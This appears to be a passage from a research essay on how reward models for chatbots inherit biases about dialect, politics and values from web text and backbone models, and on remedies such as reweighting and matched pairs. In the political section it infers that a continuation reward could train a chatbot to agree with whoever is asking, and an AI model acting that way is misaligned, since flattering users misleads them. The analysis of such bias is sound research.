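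For written chat, web-mined rewards could encourage nearly the opposite of what the students preferred. Training on continuation pairs would encourage imitation, but a handful of AAL passages, many of them not by AAL speakers, would give the reward little information about what makes a good answer to an AAL question.

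## Which values and opinions the reward favours

A reward can favour some opinions over others, just as it can favour some dialects. A reward mined from web text may favour what people often write, even when they don't approve of it.

Suppose someone joining a gym online asks a chatbot what to do about the terms and conditions, and the two possible answers are "Just tick the box" and "Check the cancellation clause first." Suppose also that 90 of every 100 people tick the box without reading anything, but 80 of the 100 think they ought to check the clause. If web text follows what people do, a language model might give the first answer nine times the probability of the second. A log-likelihood reward would then score the first answer 2.2 higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give it a 90 per cent chance of winning, even though most of the people behind the text would have chosen the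 second.

An ideal reward trained on in-batch continuation pairs would avoid this mistake. If both answers appear only after questions about terms and conditions, they are equally specific to the prompt and get equal scores. But the reward still wouldn't favour the answer people approve of, because the pairs contain no information about approval.

### What people leave unwritten

Web text is not a reliable record of what people do, because people tend to write about unusual things and leave out ordinary ones. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that writers seldom mention that grass is green, and that news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, which may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers in large text corpora were less likely to mention the colour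 of objects that have only one typical colour.

In the gym example, thousands of members tick the box, have no trouble and write nothing, while the one who can't cancel for two years writes an angry post. This reporting bias could make the cautious answer more common in web text than in life. It can help or harm a reward, depending on which experiences people find worth writing about.

Larger language models can partly compensate for what people leave out. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that large models such as GPT-3 were much better than smaller ones at naming the typical colour of an object. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) cites a less encouraging result from 2020, in which pretrained models overestimated the plausibility of very rare events. These models are old, and current ones presumably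 name the colour of grass correctly, but that doesn't remove reporting bias from a likelihood reward. The reward depends on how likely someone is to write a sentence, and a good model of web text should give a low probability to one that hardly anyone bothers to write.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) links reporting bias to efficiency, since people can leave out what they expect others to know. People probably leave out shared values too. Few write that it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, because hardly anyone disagrees, but many write about taxes and immigration. A corpus may therefore contain more text about disputed values than about shared ones, and the amount of text from each side of a dispute can affect the reward.

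### Political text in training corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the balance between left and right in six open corpora. They analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

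| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (later, more filtered pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers for Olmo 3, an open model | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
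| Preference pairs for Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the imbalance was largest in the data used for later training. More than nine in ten documents in each corpus were neutral.

The exact figures depend on how accurate the classifier is. In a test on American news articles labelled by people, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Because it missed more of the left-leaning articles, the true imbalance could be larger. It also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles as left or right. Neutral web pages such as recipes and printer manuals should be much easier to recognise, but even a 2 per cent error rate on neutral pages would account for nearly a third of the political documents found in Dolma 3. The results of a second test, on documents from the Dolma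 corpus, cover only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents, so they don't show how often the classifier mislabels neutral web pages.

A check that didn't use the classifier supports the direction of the result. In the three corpora with web addresses, Ceron and colleagues found more articles from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones. Their audit doesn't cover moral views that cut across party lines, such as what adults owe their parents.

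The team also compared the corpora with the opinions of models trained on them. For eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection, they counted the documents for and against. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides. The models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data.

This doesn't prove that the models got their political opinions from those corpora. The four pretraining corpora had very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's opinions would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a slight political lean in models that had only been pretrained, and called its source an open question, because Wikipedia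 and news sites make up only a small part of the training text. The imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found across whole corpora is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the data.

A modest imbalance in text could become a large one in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a model chooses between two fixed answers to a political question, and the left-leaning answer is 1.77 times as probable as the right-leaning one, the same ratio as in Dolma 3. If the reward is the log-probability of each answer under that same model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is:

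new odds = old odds ^ (1 + 1/β)

The left-leaning answer's share rises from 64 to 76 per cent with β = 1, and to 99.8 per cent with β = 0.1. The same would happen to a right-leaning answer that started with the same lead. Real opinions come in many wordings, so their shares would not match these figures exactly, but a reward like this could almost eliminate a substantial minority view.

An ideal continuation reward would cancel out an advantage that was the same after every prompt. But political passages probably tend to continue with text that shares their leaning, so the reward would favour answers that share the politics of the prompt. This could train a chatbot to agree with whoever is asking. This is an inference from the training objective, and Fan and colleagues did not test for it.

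### Agency and communion

The mathematical pages that Fan and colleagues used probably contain little politics, so any political or moral preferences in their reward models are more likely to come from the backbone. Christian and colleagues measured such inherited values in ten leading reward models trained on labelled preferences. Six of the models were built on Llama and four on Gemma, and they had 2 to 27 billion parameters.

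The researchers used two word lists from psychology. The first separates agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), from communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They wrote 27 versions of a question about the best thing in the world and 27 about the worst, then had each reward model score the listed words as answers.

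For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. This suggests that the scores reflected the meaning of the words, because a model that simply gave agency words high scores would have ranked them highly for both questions. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

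The Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The results for the moral themes are harder to interpret. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For questions about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both kinds of question, so their scores may not mean that they treat authority as good.

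### Tracing the difference to the backbones

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in two models that had no reward training, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They ranked 82 nouns from the agency and communion list by the probability each model assigned to them as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher for positive questions, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative questions. These results held for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

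The researchers also compared the models across their shared vocabulary. If a token has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, then log(q/p) acts like a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This measure exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would use. For example, a fragment of code with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would score 6.9. They therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability:

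score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

The code fragment now scores about 0.000003, while a word whose probability is 0.6 under Gemma and 0.2 under Llama scores −0.44. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The scores of those ten words rose more than those of any other words.

In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second-lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

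A log-likelihood reward would inherit these differences directly, at least for single-word answers. The results also show that different developers can get different values from web text. Meta and Google both train on large amounts of it, but their models rank freedom and love differently. The cause could be the pages each company chose, the other data it added or the way it trained the models.

### How much preference data weakens the effect

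Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from two collections. More pairs reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, while the choice of collection had little effect. The researchers conclude that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and even 100,000 training pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen and either Gemma or Llama. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap seemed to widen. The team also examined two published reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. These still differed strikingly, but their training method preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, and so may also preserve its values.

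One pass through the data Fan and colleagues published provides more than twice as many comparisons as Christian and colleagues used in their largest run. But it probably changes inherited values less, because few comparisons between mathematical passages would involve choosing between independence and friendship. Scoring the same word lists with Fan and colleagues' Llama-based and Qwen-based models would show how much of the difference remains.

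### Common words and the names of groups

An earlier study of the same ten reward models, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), found another possible effect of pretraining. Christian, Kirk and colleagues had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer, then tested whether more frequent English words got higher scores. Because positive words tend to be more common, they repeated the analysis after adjusting for how positive each word was.

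| Question | Models that favoured frequent words | After adjusting for positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For the question about the best thing, the positive meanings of common words explain most of the models' apparent preference for them. That explanation fails for the question about the worst thing, where eight models still preferred common words. Christian and colleagues compare this to the way people come to like things they have seen often, and suspect that the backbone's word probabilities carry over into the reward. If so, even reward models trained on labelled pairs behave a little like log-likelihood rewards.

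The team also compared the models' rankings with those of 12,515 volunteers on EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Out of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Breathing" about 17th and "Electronics" 78th. The models ranked them 321st and 3,966th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that learning values only from language may leave blind spots. Reporting bias may contribute, because people rarely write about how much they value breathing.

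A more worrying difference concerned "Black people", which the volunteers ranked about 203rd and the models 6,591st on average. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't. But the researchers also found words for gay people among the lowest-scoring tokens. They think the likely cause is training to avoid harmful answers. If the names of minority groups often appear in rejected answers, a reward model can learn to give the names themselves low scores.

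Training on in-batch continuation pairs should avoid this problem, because each passage that mentions a group is the chosen continuation for its own prompt and a rejected one for the others. But the bias could still come from a tuned backbone or from a filter such as C4's blocklist.

### Whose opinions existing reward models match

To judge whether web-mined rewards are less biased, researchers need to know whose opinions conventional reward models reflect. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven of these models 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each model scored every answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

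Some models matched people's opinions better than others overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely.

A reward model that favours no answer could produce a similar ranking. Suppose it scores four answers equally, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the scores convert to 25 per cent for each answer. If one group's answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent, the model's match with that group is 0.95 on the scale Elle used, where 1 is perfect. If another group's answers split 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, the match is only 0.73. The model seems to favour the first group only because its members disagree more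 with one another. People with strong political views may answer more like the second group, so part of the ranking could reflect how divided each group is.

Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a short biography or other text describing someone from the target group. The models usually matched the group better without this text. If web-mined rewards respond the same way, a developer couldn't correct for an overrepresented community just by naming a different one in the prompt.

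The models varied more on tests of stereotypes. In one test, they chose between a stereotyped answer, one that went against the stereotype, and one saying there wasn't enough information. One model never chose the last option, while another tended to choose it. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about certain other groups.

### Opinions across countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared language models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before this training, Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion better than American opinion by 2.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it matched American opinion better by 3.5 points. Its lean towards American over Jordanian opinion also grew, from 0.3 to 4.5 points, as did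 its lean towards American over Chinese opinion, from 1.4 to 3.1 points. There was no significant change relative to German or Australian opinion.

On these questions, the model trained mainly on web text was less American in its opinions than the finished chatbot. This is some of the best evidence that later training can add a bias that web text alone would not produce. However, pretrained models are poor at following instructions, and one that answers almost at random will seem closest to the country whose opinions are most evenly divided.

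Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model Starling, one of the seven that Elle studied. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries in two Gallup polls of Americans, Starling's ranking correlated with the results at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

GPT-4, rather than American annotators, produced the training labels for Starling and for UltraFeedback, the dataset behind another of the seven models. These results therefore can't show how a reward trained only on people's judgements would behave. GPT-4 may have learned the ranking from the web, from its own annotators or from both.

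Starling's ranking also had little effect on the chatbot trained with it, which ranked countries much as its backbone did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries may have been too rare in training for the reward to change the chatbot's answers. A bias in a web-mined reward could likewise have little effect in reinforcement learning if the training prompts never elicit it. The bias is more likely to affect answers under best-of-N selection, because the reward model scores answers to whatever users ask.

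In another test, the models had to guess a secret word from a conversation between two players. Training one model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Later preference training changed the results much less. Replacing annotators only at the reward stage would therefore leave such gaps largely in place.

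### Are web-mined rewards less biased?

Fan and colleagues suggest in their concluding remarks that web-mined rewards are "potentially less biased", but they did not test this. It could be true. A small team of annotators may share a background that differs from that of most users, and a company's instructions tell them what to count as helpful or harmful. Web writers have no such instructions. For example, rating instructions may have caused the low scores for the names of minority groups, and continuation pairs might avoid that bias.

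It is much harder to find out whose values a reward reflects when it is mined from the web than when it is learned from annotators' labels, because developers can survey annotators but not the unknown writers of most web pages. Ryan and colleagues note, however, that although OpenAI reported the demographics of the annotators for InstructGPT, an early chat model, most developers of human-written preference datasets since then have not done so.

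Annotators can also explain their choices, such as whether they rejected an answer about assisted dying for its opinion, its tone or a factual mistake. A continuation pair has no such reason behind it. Forum voters make judgements but rarely have to give reasons, which may be part of why it is hard to interpret the lack of lasting improvement on subjective tests in WorldPM, the vote-trained reward model.

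Annotators and people who post online also differ in what they have consented to. Annotators know that a company wants their judgements and can refuse the work. Someone who posted in 2012 about caring for a dying parent did not agree to provide an example of how a chatbot should talk about death. That person could reasonably object even if the resulting reward treated every group equally.

Web mining seems most likely to reduce biases that come from rating instructions and least likely to reduce those inherited from the backbone. A fair test would compare the values of web-mined and conventional reward models built on the same backbone. Fan and colleagues compared their models with conventional ones of similar size, including one from the same Llama 3.2 family, but only on accuracy. Christian and colleagues compared values, but only among reward models trained on labelled preferences. Neither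 comparison is enough to support the claim about bias.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by training three reward models on the same backbone, one each on web continuations, forum votes and labelled pairs. They could test all three on the same word lists and survey questions, and on full-length answers that express different opinions equally well. The backbone's own probabilities would be the baseline for measuring how far each kind of training changed its values. To judge whether those changes were improvements, the researchers would also need to ask people from several countries and political groups which answers they approve of.

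## What reweighting and other remedies can do

When a corpus has too little text from some group, a developer can give that text more weight. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. The method works less well on web corpora, where the shortages are much larger and nobody knows for certain who wrote what. Its effect also depends on how the reward uses the text.

### Weights and effective sample size

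Reweighting gives every document in a group the same weight:

weight = group's target share / group's share of the corpus

A developer can reweight a document by sampling it in proportion to its weight, or by multiplying its contribution to the training loss by that weight. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls the general aim distribution matching. It separates filtering, which uses a document once or not at all, from mixing, which can use it many times. A quality filter is therefore a crude form of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

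A classifier labelled 0.007 per cent of documents in the RedPajama corpus as African American Language (AAL), or 70 in a million. Reweighting could raise that share to, say, 13 per cent, roughly Black Americans' share of the US population, though this target is only illustrative because many Black Americans don't use AAL. Each AAL document would then get a weight of 0.13/0.00007, or about 1,857, and every other document would get 0.87.

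The weighted corpus has the intended proportions but much less usable information. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, this is simply the number of documents. Here the weights add up to a million and their squares to about 242 million, so the effective sample size is about 4,100. An average taken over the weighted million is roughly as uncertain as one taken over 4,100 documents with equal weights. Smaller targets cost far less:

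| Target share for AAL | Weight of each AAL document | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007% (no change) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 988,000 |
| 1% | 143 | 415,000 |
| 5% | 714 | 27,000 |
| 13% | 1,857 | 4,100 |

Every row still has only 70 AAL documents. A model trained on each of them 1,857 times may memorise them, along with the topics their few writers happened to discuss.

### Wrong labels and missing text

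Suppose that half of the 70 labels are wrong, which is close to what native speakers found when they checked such labels in C4. Real AAL then gets only 6.5 per cent of the total weight. Mislabelled pages, such as lists of rappers' names, get the other 6.5 per cent, up from 0.0035 per cent before reweighting. The developer could double the weights to bring real AAL up to 13 per cent, but the mislabelled pages' share would rise by the same amount. Any AAL pages that the classifier missed would lose influence, because they get the same reduced weight as everything else.

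A stricter cutoff wouldn't help because this classifier's most confident labels were the least accurate. Checking the labels by hand would help. One native speaker could read 70 documents in a day or two, but a corpus of a billion documents with the same share of such documents would have 70,000.

Reweighting can't help a group that has no documents in the corpus. It also can't restore parts of a group's language that are missing from the documents that are there. Deas and colleagues used software to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL in C4. Some features that are common in both urban and rural speech were extremely rare there, including negative auxiliary inversion, as in "Can't nobody stop him." C4's blocklist made every feature rarer and changed their ranking by frequency. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before the blocklist but far less prominent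 afterwards. The researchers suggest that filtering may therefore affect speakers differently depending on their region and class. Multiplying the weight of the surviving documents by 1,857 would leave the distorted mix of features in place and give it much more influence.

### Why the effect depends on the reward

In the earlier invented corpus, 99 per cent of documents are in variety A and 1 per cent in variety B. Suppose a developer raises B's share of documents to 13 per cent by sampling them more often. B's share of all continuations then rises from 1.0 to 11.8 per cent, which is less than 13 because B documents sometimes switch to A.

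The weights don't change how a passage in A or B typically continues. But with in-batch continuation pairs, the same batch supplies the rejected texts, so B becomes more common among those too. After a prompt in A, the ideal lead of the A answer becomes:

log(0.999/0.8821) − log(0.001/0.1179) = 4.89

After a prompt in B, the lead of the B answer becomes:

log(0.9/0.1179) − log(0.1/0.8821) = 4.21

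The table compares these leads with the original leads and with those of a log-likelihood reward. The calculation assumes that prompts that reveal no variety gain B continuations at the same rate as the whole corpus.

| Prompt | Log-likelihood, B at 1% | Log-likelihood, B at 13% | Continuation pairs, B at 1% | Continuation pairs, B at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in A | A by 6.91 | A by 6.91 | A by 2.31 | A by 4.89 |
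| Written in B | B by 2.20 | B by 2.20 | B by 6.79 | B by 4.21 |
| Reveals no variety | A by 4.60 | A by 2.01 | None | None |

For the log-likelihood reward, reweighting does roughly what the developer wanted: it more than halves A's lead after prompts that reveal no variety. The continuation reward had no such lead, and reweighting shifts its scores by 2.58 in A's favour after both A and B prompts. This happens because the continuation reward measures how much more likely a text is after a given prompt than in general. Once B is common in general, a B prompt raises the likelihood of B text by less.

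The result changes again if the developer applies the same weights in the loss instead of the sampling. The rejected texts are then still 1 per cent B. The leads after A and B prompts remain 2.31 and 6.79, but after a prompt that reveals no variety, the B answer leads by 2.58, because B has become a sign of chosen text. A chatbot trained on that reward might start answering bare equations in Indian English.

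These figures describe the ideal optimum for an invented corpus, and Fan and colleagues did not train a reward model on reweighted text. In practice, sampling B more often could still help. With 7,000 passages, comparisons between two B passages would rise from about 22 to about 3,300, which would give the model more training in telling a good B answer from a bad one, although those comparisons would all come from the same 70 passages.

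### Reweighting in practice

Developers of multilingual models often use temperature sampling, which raises each language's share of the corpus to a power α between 0 and 1 and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. (The temperature is 1/α.) If one language has 99 per cent of the pages and another has 1 per cent, the smaller one gets 3.9 per cent of the training samples with α = 0.7, 20 per cent with α = 0.3 and half with α = 0. With α = 0.3, each page in the smaller language appears in training about 20 times as often as it would without reweighting.

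The formula depends on how much text a language has, not how many people speak it. German and Spanish, which have similar shares of websites, would therefore get similar weights, although Spanish has far more speakers. Some developers don't rebalance at all. Sabolčec and colleagues, for example, kept the original language proportions when they trained their multilingual models.

In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained retrieval models, which find documents that answer a query, on data sampled more evenly across languages and topics. On a benchmark covering 16 languages, their method raised the average ranking score of mE5, an existing multilingual model, from 66.5 to 67.4. Swahili rose from 74.9 to 75.4, while English fell from 52.9 to 52.1. They also changed how they chose rejected documents, so the sampling may account for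 only part of the average gain.

Other methods tune the mixture of domains, such as books, code and web pages. Albalak and colleagues note that these methods commonly give a whole domain a single value. That is too coarse to help a language variety. If AAL makes up 0.007 per cent of web text, doubling the weight of web text raises AAL to at most 0.014 per cent of the corpus.

Mixture methods look for the weights that give the lowest loss or the best benchmark results, so a group's share rises only if its text helps with those. The mixture of formats that Wettig and colleagues tuned for two benchmarks had almost no transcripts or user reviews, even though people produce plenty of both.

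Training for the worst-off group comes closer to addressing unfairness. Instead of reducing the average loss, the developer reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

objective = minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

The algorithm keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest average loss, but with continuation pairs this could be the wrong group. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.05 when the two texts are in different varieties, because it can pick the one that matches the prompt's variety. When both texts are in the same variety, its loss is 0.30 in A and 0.60 in B. In the original corpus, 99 per cent of the rejected texts are in A, so the average loss is about 0.30 for A prompts and 0.06 for B prompts. The algorithm would therefore shift weight towards A, even though the model's loss on pairs of B texts is twice its loss on pairs of A texts.

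The developer could avoid this by calculating each group's loss only from comparisons within the group. Mislabelled pages would still be a problem, because if half the pages labelled B are spam that the model can't predict, their high loss would cause them to be given even more weight.

### Matching the rejected text

A developer can also leave the corpus as it is and change which texts the model compares. If the chosen and rejected texts share a dialect and a genre, the model has to tell them apart by something else, preferably their content.

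Matching the overall shares is not enough. Li and colleagues show this for length with a small numerical example, and the same numbers work for two language varieties and two topics:

| Topic | Chosen, in A | Chosen, in B | Rejected, in A | Rejected, in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Legal advice | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Varieties A and B each make up half of the chosen texts and half of the rejected ones, so an audit of the totals would show no imbalance. But among recipes, A is four times as common in the chosen texts as in the rejected ones, and B is a quarter as common. The ideal reward therefore scores a recipe in A higher than one in B by log 16, or 2.77, and does the reverse for legal advice. The developer has to match the varieties within each topic and genre.

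Matching the two texts in each pair may not be enough either. Li and colleagues used batches of eight pairs and compared every chosen caption with every rejected one. Only one comparison in eight was between a caption and its own edited copy. The rest were between captions of different images, which could differ in length, so they could introduce a preference for length. They could introduce a preference for a dialect in the same way.

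One solution is to fill each batch with texts of the same kind. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) describes two precedents from retrieval. In tests of Snowflake's Arctic Embed models, drawing each batch from a single source worked better than mixing sources. According to the report on another model, Nomic Embed, the technique prevents "source-specific shortcuts". Huang and colleagues kept each batch to one language but mixed the topics, because a document in the wrong language is too easy to reject. Retrieval models train on a loss much like the one for continuation pairs, so the technique should carry over, but these results don't show that it would make a reward fairer.

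Drawing each batch from a single variety would certainly make better use of scarce text. In single-variety batches of 32, 70 passages in B provide about 2,170 comparisons, nearly all of them between two B passages. Mixed batches provide about 22 such comparisons. The developer repeats no text and needs only the labels. The ideal reward would then favour neither variety, whatever the prompt, so it would stop encouraging a chatbot to copy the user's dialect. That may suit people like the students in the study by Finch and colleagues, who preferred mainstream wording from a chatbot.

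Such training would still leave any bias in the backbone, and the scoring head can easily detect dialect. Yang trained simple classifiers on the internal states of nine language models to tell whether a problem was in AAL or Mainstream US English, and the classifiers were right at least 99 per cent of the time. When Yang made the models read the text one character at a time, accuracy fell but stayed above 86 per cent for every model. Changing the tokeniser would therefore not prevent the scoring head from detecting a writer's dialect.

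To correct an inherited preference for one dialect, a developer could add pairs with the same content in both dialects and label each dialect as preferred half the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the two versions score the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly added pairs in which the answer with exaggerated jargon was labeled as worse, mixed with ordinary chatbot comparisons to avoid distorting the rest of the reward. Treating several biases at once reduced the reliance on length, jargon and vagueness without lowering quality. But those pairs trained the model to penalize a feature, whereas pairs for dialect would need balanced labels because dialect shouldn't affect the score.

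Dialect may be harder to correct than jargon. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models to treat matched AAL and mainstream tweets alike reduced the gap for half of the traits tested. The training worked less well when the models compared the two dialects directly. That is a warning for reward models, which developers use to choose between answers, although the experiment didn't test them.

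Matched pairs also need good translations, which are hard to check automatically. Yang used an embedding model to score the similarity of two versions of a text, with 1 meaning identical. AAL tweets and their human rewrites in mainstream English averaged 0.92. Mainstream tweets and copies of them with some characters swapped at random scored higher, at 0.956, although a reader would find the copies garbled. A developer who used this measure to screen translations could keep misspelled text and discard real AAL.

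Translation software can leave its own traces in the text. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes retrieval models that learn to detect whether a rejected document was found or generated, and use that as a shortcut. Its remedy includes a training penalty that makes the scores less informative about a document's source. A reward model trained on machine-translated AAL might need a similar remedy.

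Planting factual errors requires no translation. A program could change "since 2009" to "since 2019" in an AAL passage without changing the dialect, genre or author's style. Li and colleagues made 22,000 pairs of captions this way in 10 seconds on one processor core. Some of the originals can be wrong. In their simplified model, if 90 per cent of the originals are correct, the ideal reward scores a correct version 2.20 above an incorrect one. If only 60 per cent are correct, the difference falls to 0.41.

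But spotting planted errors is easier than judging real answers. The trained heads scored a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93 per cent of the time, but they couldn't pick the most truthful of 16 generated captions. Training on the captioning model's own mistakes worked better. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to sort the model's outputs into right and wrong, then trained a head on 3,462 right-wrong pairs. The captions this head selected mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the model's default captions.

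A developer could do the same for AAL by having a chatbot answer questions written in it, checking the answers with a program and training the reward on the results. This would work only for questions whose answers a program can check. The new reward might also score lower on a leaderboard even if it had improved on AAL, since the head that chose better captions scored lower on a general benchmark than the one it replaced (0.615 against 0.679).

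### Testing filters on many varieties

Matching can't restore pages that a filter has removed, so developers also need to test their filters. The basic test is to run comparable pages in several varieties through a filter and compare the pass rates at the cutoff in use. Developers need only about 1,350 pages in each variety for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 10 to 7 per cent. They would usually need fewer if the pages had the same content in each variety.

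Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, which shows that testing on this scale is practical, but a better test would have a person, rather than a classifier, confirm each page's language variety. It should also include several genres, since a filter may accept AAL interviews but reject AAL lyrics.

Repairing a filter takes more computing than testing it. When Sabolčec and colleagues adapted English filters to other languages, translating the sample pages into English took roughly 750 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Training language models to check the results took about 33,000 more hours.

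The same approach might work for dialects. Software would translate an AAL page into Mainstream US English, the filter would score the translation, and the original page would go into the corpus. The page's grammar could then no longer lower its score, though a chatty style still could.

Sabolčec and colleagues told their translator to preserve a page's style, including its mistakes, so that the page would be filtered fairly. That instruction would need particular care with AAL, because someone would have to decide whether "She be working" is grammar to translate or a mistake to preserve. The same question of language ideology arises with the filter itself.

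### Text gathered with a community's consent

A developer can also ask people for new text. Unlike reweighting, this adds information and lets the writers state which language varieties they use. If AAL speakers contributed 1,000 documents to the million-document corpus, the weight needed for a 13 per cent target would fall from 1,857 to about 122, and the effective sample size would rise from 4,100 to about 60,000.

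The amounts are manageable for a reward model. Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens, and 13 per cent of that is about 1.4 million tokens, or 1.1 million words. That is about 120 hours of conversation at 150 words a minute, or 2,000 words each from 550 people. At a hypothetical $60 a person, the writing would cost $33,000, plus the cost of recruiting contributors and checking their text. Thirteen per cent of a trillion-token pretraining corpus would be about 90,000 times as much text. Consent-based collection could therefore change the text used to train the reward model, but probably not the text used to pretrain its backbone.

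The new text would have to include AAL in genres other than conversation. Deas and colleagues argue that corpora need more natural dialogue in AAL, which is true of a general corpus. But if a reward's AAL examples were all conversations and its mainstream examples were all mathematical pages, the model could treat AAL as a sign of casual chat. Some contributors would therefore need to write explanations of mathematical topics, such as geometry, in AAL.

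Consent also has to cover the actual use. People might donate stories to a language archive but object to a company using them to decide how a chatbot should talk. Contributors who change their minds can have their text deleted, but it still influences a trained reward until the developer retrains that reward. The people who agree to take part may also be unusually trusting or unusually short of money, so a consenting sample can still misrepresent a community.

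### Separate rewards for separate communities

A single reward is a compromise when communities want different things. In the earlier example of two forums, the larger one's votes gave formal answers a lead of 1.05 whenever the prompt didn't reveal the forum. A separate reward for the smaller forum, where the casual answer wins 80 per cent of the time, would give casual answers a lead of 1.39.

Training extra rewards needn't take much compute. The smallest head that Li and colleagues trained has 2,048 parameters and sits on a frozen backbone. They estimate that training it takes about a thousandth of the compute needed to fine-tune the whole model. Many communities could share one backbone and each have its own head, possibly trained on just a few thousand pairs. The evidence comes from image captions, so heads for text might need more data. The heads would also share any bias in the backbone.

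The system then has to decide which reward applies to whom. It could guess from a user's dialect, which language models detect easily, but dialect would be a poor guide. An AAL speaker may want mainstream answers at work and something else at home, or may belong to a religious community whose views matter more to the conversation than dialect does. Letting users choose avoids the guess, but many would keep the default, which the developer would still have to set.

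Separate rewards also don't protect minorities inside a community. One in five voters in the casual forum preferred the formal answer, and the forum's own reward would overrule them. On political questions, a reward for each group could train a chatbot to repeat the group's opinions back to it. A developer could limit this by adding two scores together:

total score = shared score for accuracy and safety + community's score for style

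Whether this works depends on keeping style and substance apart, which is difficult in practice. Bluntness about a medical diagnosis, for example, involves both.

### Who sets the target

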